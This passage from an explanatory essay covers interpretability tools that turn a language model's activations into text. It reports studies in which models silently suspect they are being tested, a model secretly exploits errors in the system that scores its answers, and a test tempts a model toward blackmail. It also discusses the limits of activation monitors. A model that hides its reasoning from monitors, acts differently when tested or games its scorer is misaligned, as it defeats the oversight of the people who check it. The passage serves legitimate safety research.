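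That edit may have just made the word "mouse" more likely, a problem that a second experiment avoids. A user asked for an odd number, but according to the system's instructions, even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and again added the difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than before, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. This is better evidence that the label fits, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers. However, the setup is fragile, and the original behaviour didn't appear when the researchers used the public version of the model.

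In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, even when the prompt contained no obvious clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they later found such examples. The explanations were useful here because they led to a prediction that people could check without them.

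A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as suspicious if the explanation of any token mentioned a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing tests, met this standard, so they took 4% as the background rate. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those the model never mentioned its suspicion in writing.

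They then pushed the model's activations toward or away from suspicion, which raised or lowered the measured rate on all six tests they tried. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic never raised the rate, and often lowered it. These results support the claim that the measure rises and falls with suspicion, but not that the rate itself is accurate. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the explanations mentioned suspicion less often than the model's own writing did.

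Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to an AI auditor investigating a model that had secretly learned to exploit known errors in the system that scores its answers. With the explanations, the auditor could find this root cause without access to the training data. Features from a sparse autoencoder revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive. Explanations from a later layer also mentioned the habits but not the motive.

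The verbaliser may not have read the whole secret from the activation. It started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had the same secret in its own weights, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. An activation about chocolate might have been enough for it to fill in the rest from those weights. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes results in which explanations drew on the verbaliser's own processing instead of the monitored model's. An auditor who wants to uncover a secret can use either source, but a monitor meant to detect whether the model is currently acting on the secret needs explanations based on that model's own activity.

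### Monitoring what models don't write down

Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to focus on fully explaining how networks work, and now prioritises research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey says it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

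A monitor that translates activity into text could still miss what a model can't put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that a model can report and reason with only a small part of its activity, while much more goes on automatically. The paper's tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model is ready to express. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that ignores the noisiest activations and filters out spurious words. In early tests, it was better at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Neither version is designed to describe the automatic activity.

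### Grounded for an observer

Someone who relies on a monitor doesn't need the network's symbols to mean anything to the network. One definition from AI alignment research makes grounding relative to an observer instead. The observer has variables of their own, such as "the corner is empty". Let *b* be one of these variables, and let *â* be the observer's estimate of one of the network's symbols. The symbol is perfectly grounded for this observer if some variable *b* satisfies

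*P*(*â* = *n* | *H*) = *P*(*b* = *n* | *H*)

for every value *n* and every history *H* of what the observer might have seen. *P* stands for the observer's own probabilities. In the puzzle, an observer who thinks there is a 70% chance that the corner is empty must also think there is a 70% chance that the unit's output is 1.

This is too strict for most purposes. If the observer knows that the unit's output is 1 but can plainly see a tile in the corner, the equation would require them to disbelieve what they see. A more useful question is which of the observer's variables a symbol tracks, and under what conditions. In bright pictures, the unit tracks "the corner is empty", so someone who can't see the puzzle would do well to trust it. In dim pictures, someone who can see the puzzle should trust their own judgement instead.

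The definition suits networks such as Latplan's, which may spread information over many units. The observer can treat a whole pattern of bits as one symbol and match it with the statement "tile 7 is in the corner".

But the equation contains only the observer's own beliefs. It can hold for a pattern that the network never uses, such as the colour difference between the two cameras, or for an observer who is overconfident. Meeting the definition therefore doesn't show that a feature has a role in the network, and an observer should base the probabilities on tests.

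### When to rely on a feature

The tests that the puzzle unit has passed determine how far an engineer can trust it. The table uses the unit to show what each kind of evidence supports.

| Evidence | What it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The label fits the inputs that activate the feature most | A description of those inputs | Weaker responses may have other causes, such as the dark tile |
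| The label predicts the feature's activity on new inputs of the same kind | Predictions on similar inputs | Rare mistakes may become common when conditions change |
| The score is much higher than for an untrained network | The claim that training shaped the feature | The network may not use it |
| Changing the feature changes behaviour as the label predicts | The claim that the network uses it in that way | Something else may also activate it |
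| The label still works on inputs chosen to separate it from its rivals | Reliance under the conditions tested | Conditions that nobody has tested |

The label "gap" passes the first two tests easily. When 5% of the pictures are dim, only about one response in 20 is to the dark tile. But if someone uses the system in the evening, when every picture is dim, the unit responds to the tile as often as to the gap. Only the proportion of dim pictures has changed, but half of the unit's responses are now wrong according to the label, and the planner will keep proposing impossible moves.

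To rely on the label in the evening, an engineer has to test it on evening pictures, including the tiles most likely to be mistaken for the gap. The number of pictures determines how strong a claim the test can support. A unit that made one mistake per thousand pictures would have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 3,000 independent pictures (0.999 to the power 3,000). A perfect result on 3,000 evening pictures is therefore good evidence that the unit's evening error rate is below one in a thousand, but it is not evidence about its error rate in fog.

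No one can label examples with certainty for a feature such as "the model suspects a test". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the best available substitute, which is to change something that should raise or lower the suspicion and see whether the measure moves as expected. This can justify using the measure to compare two versions of a test, but a low reading doesn't prove that a model suspects nothing, because the verbaliser may have failed to put the suspicion into words.

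Further training can also change what a feature responds to. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons acquired earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their verbalisers seem to work on related versions of a model, though they didn't study this carefully. An engineer could therefore start from the old labels after an update, but would have to repeat the tests before relying on them.
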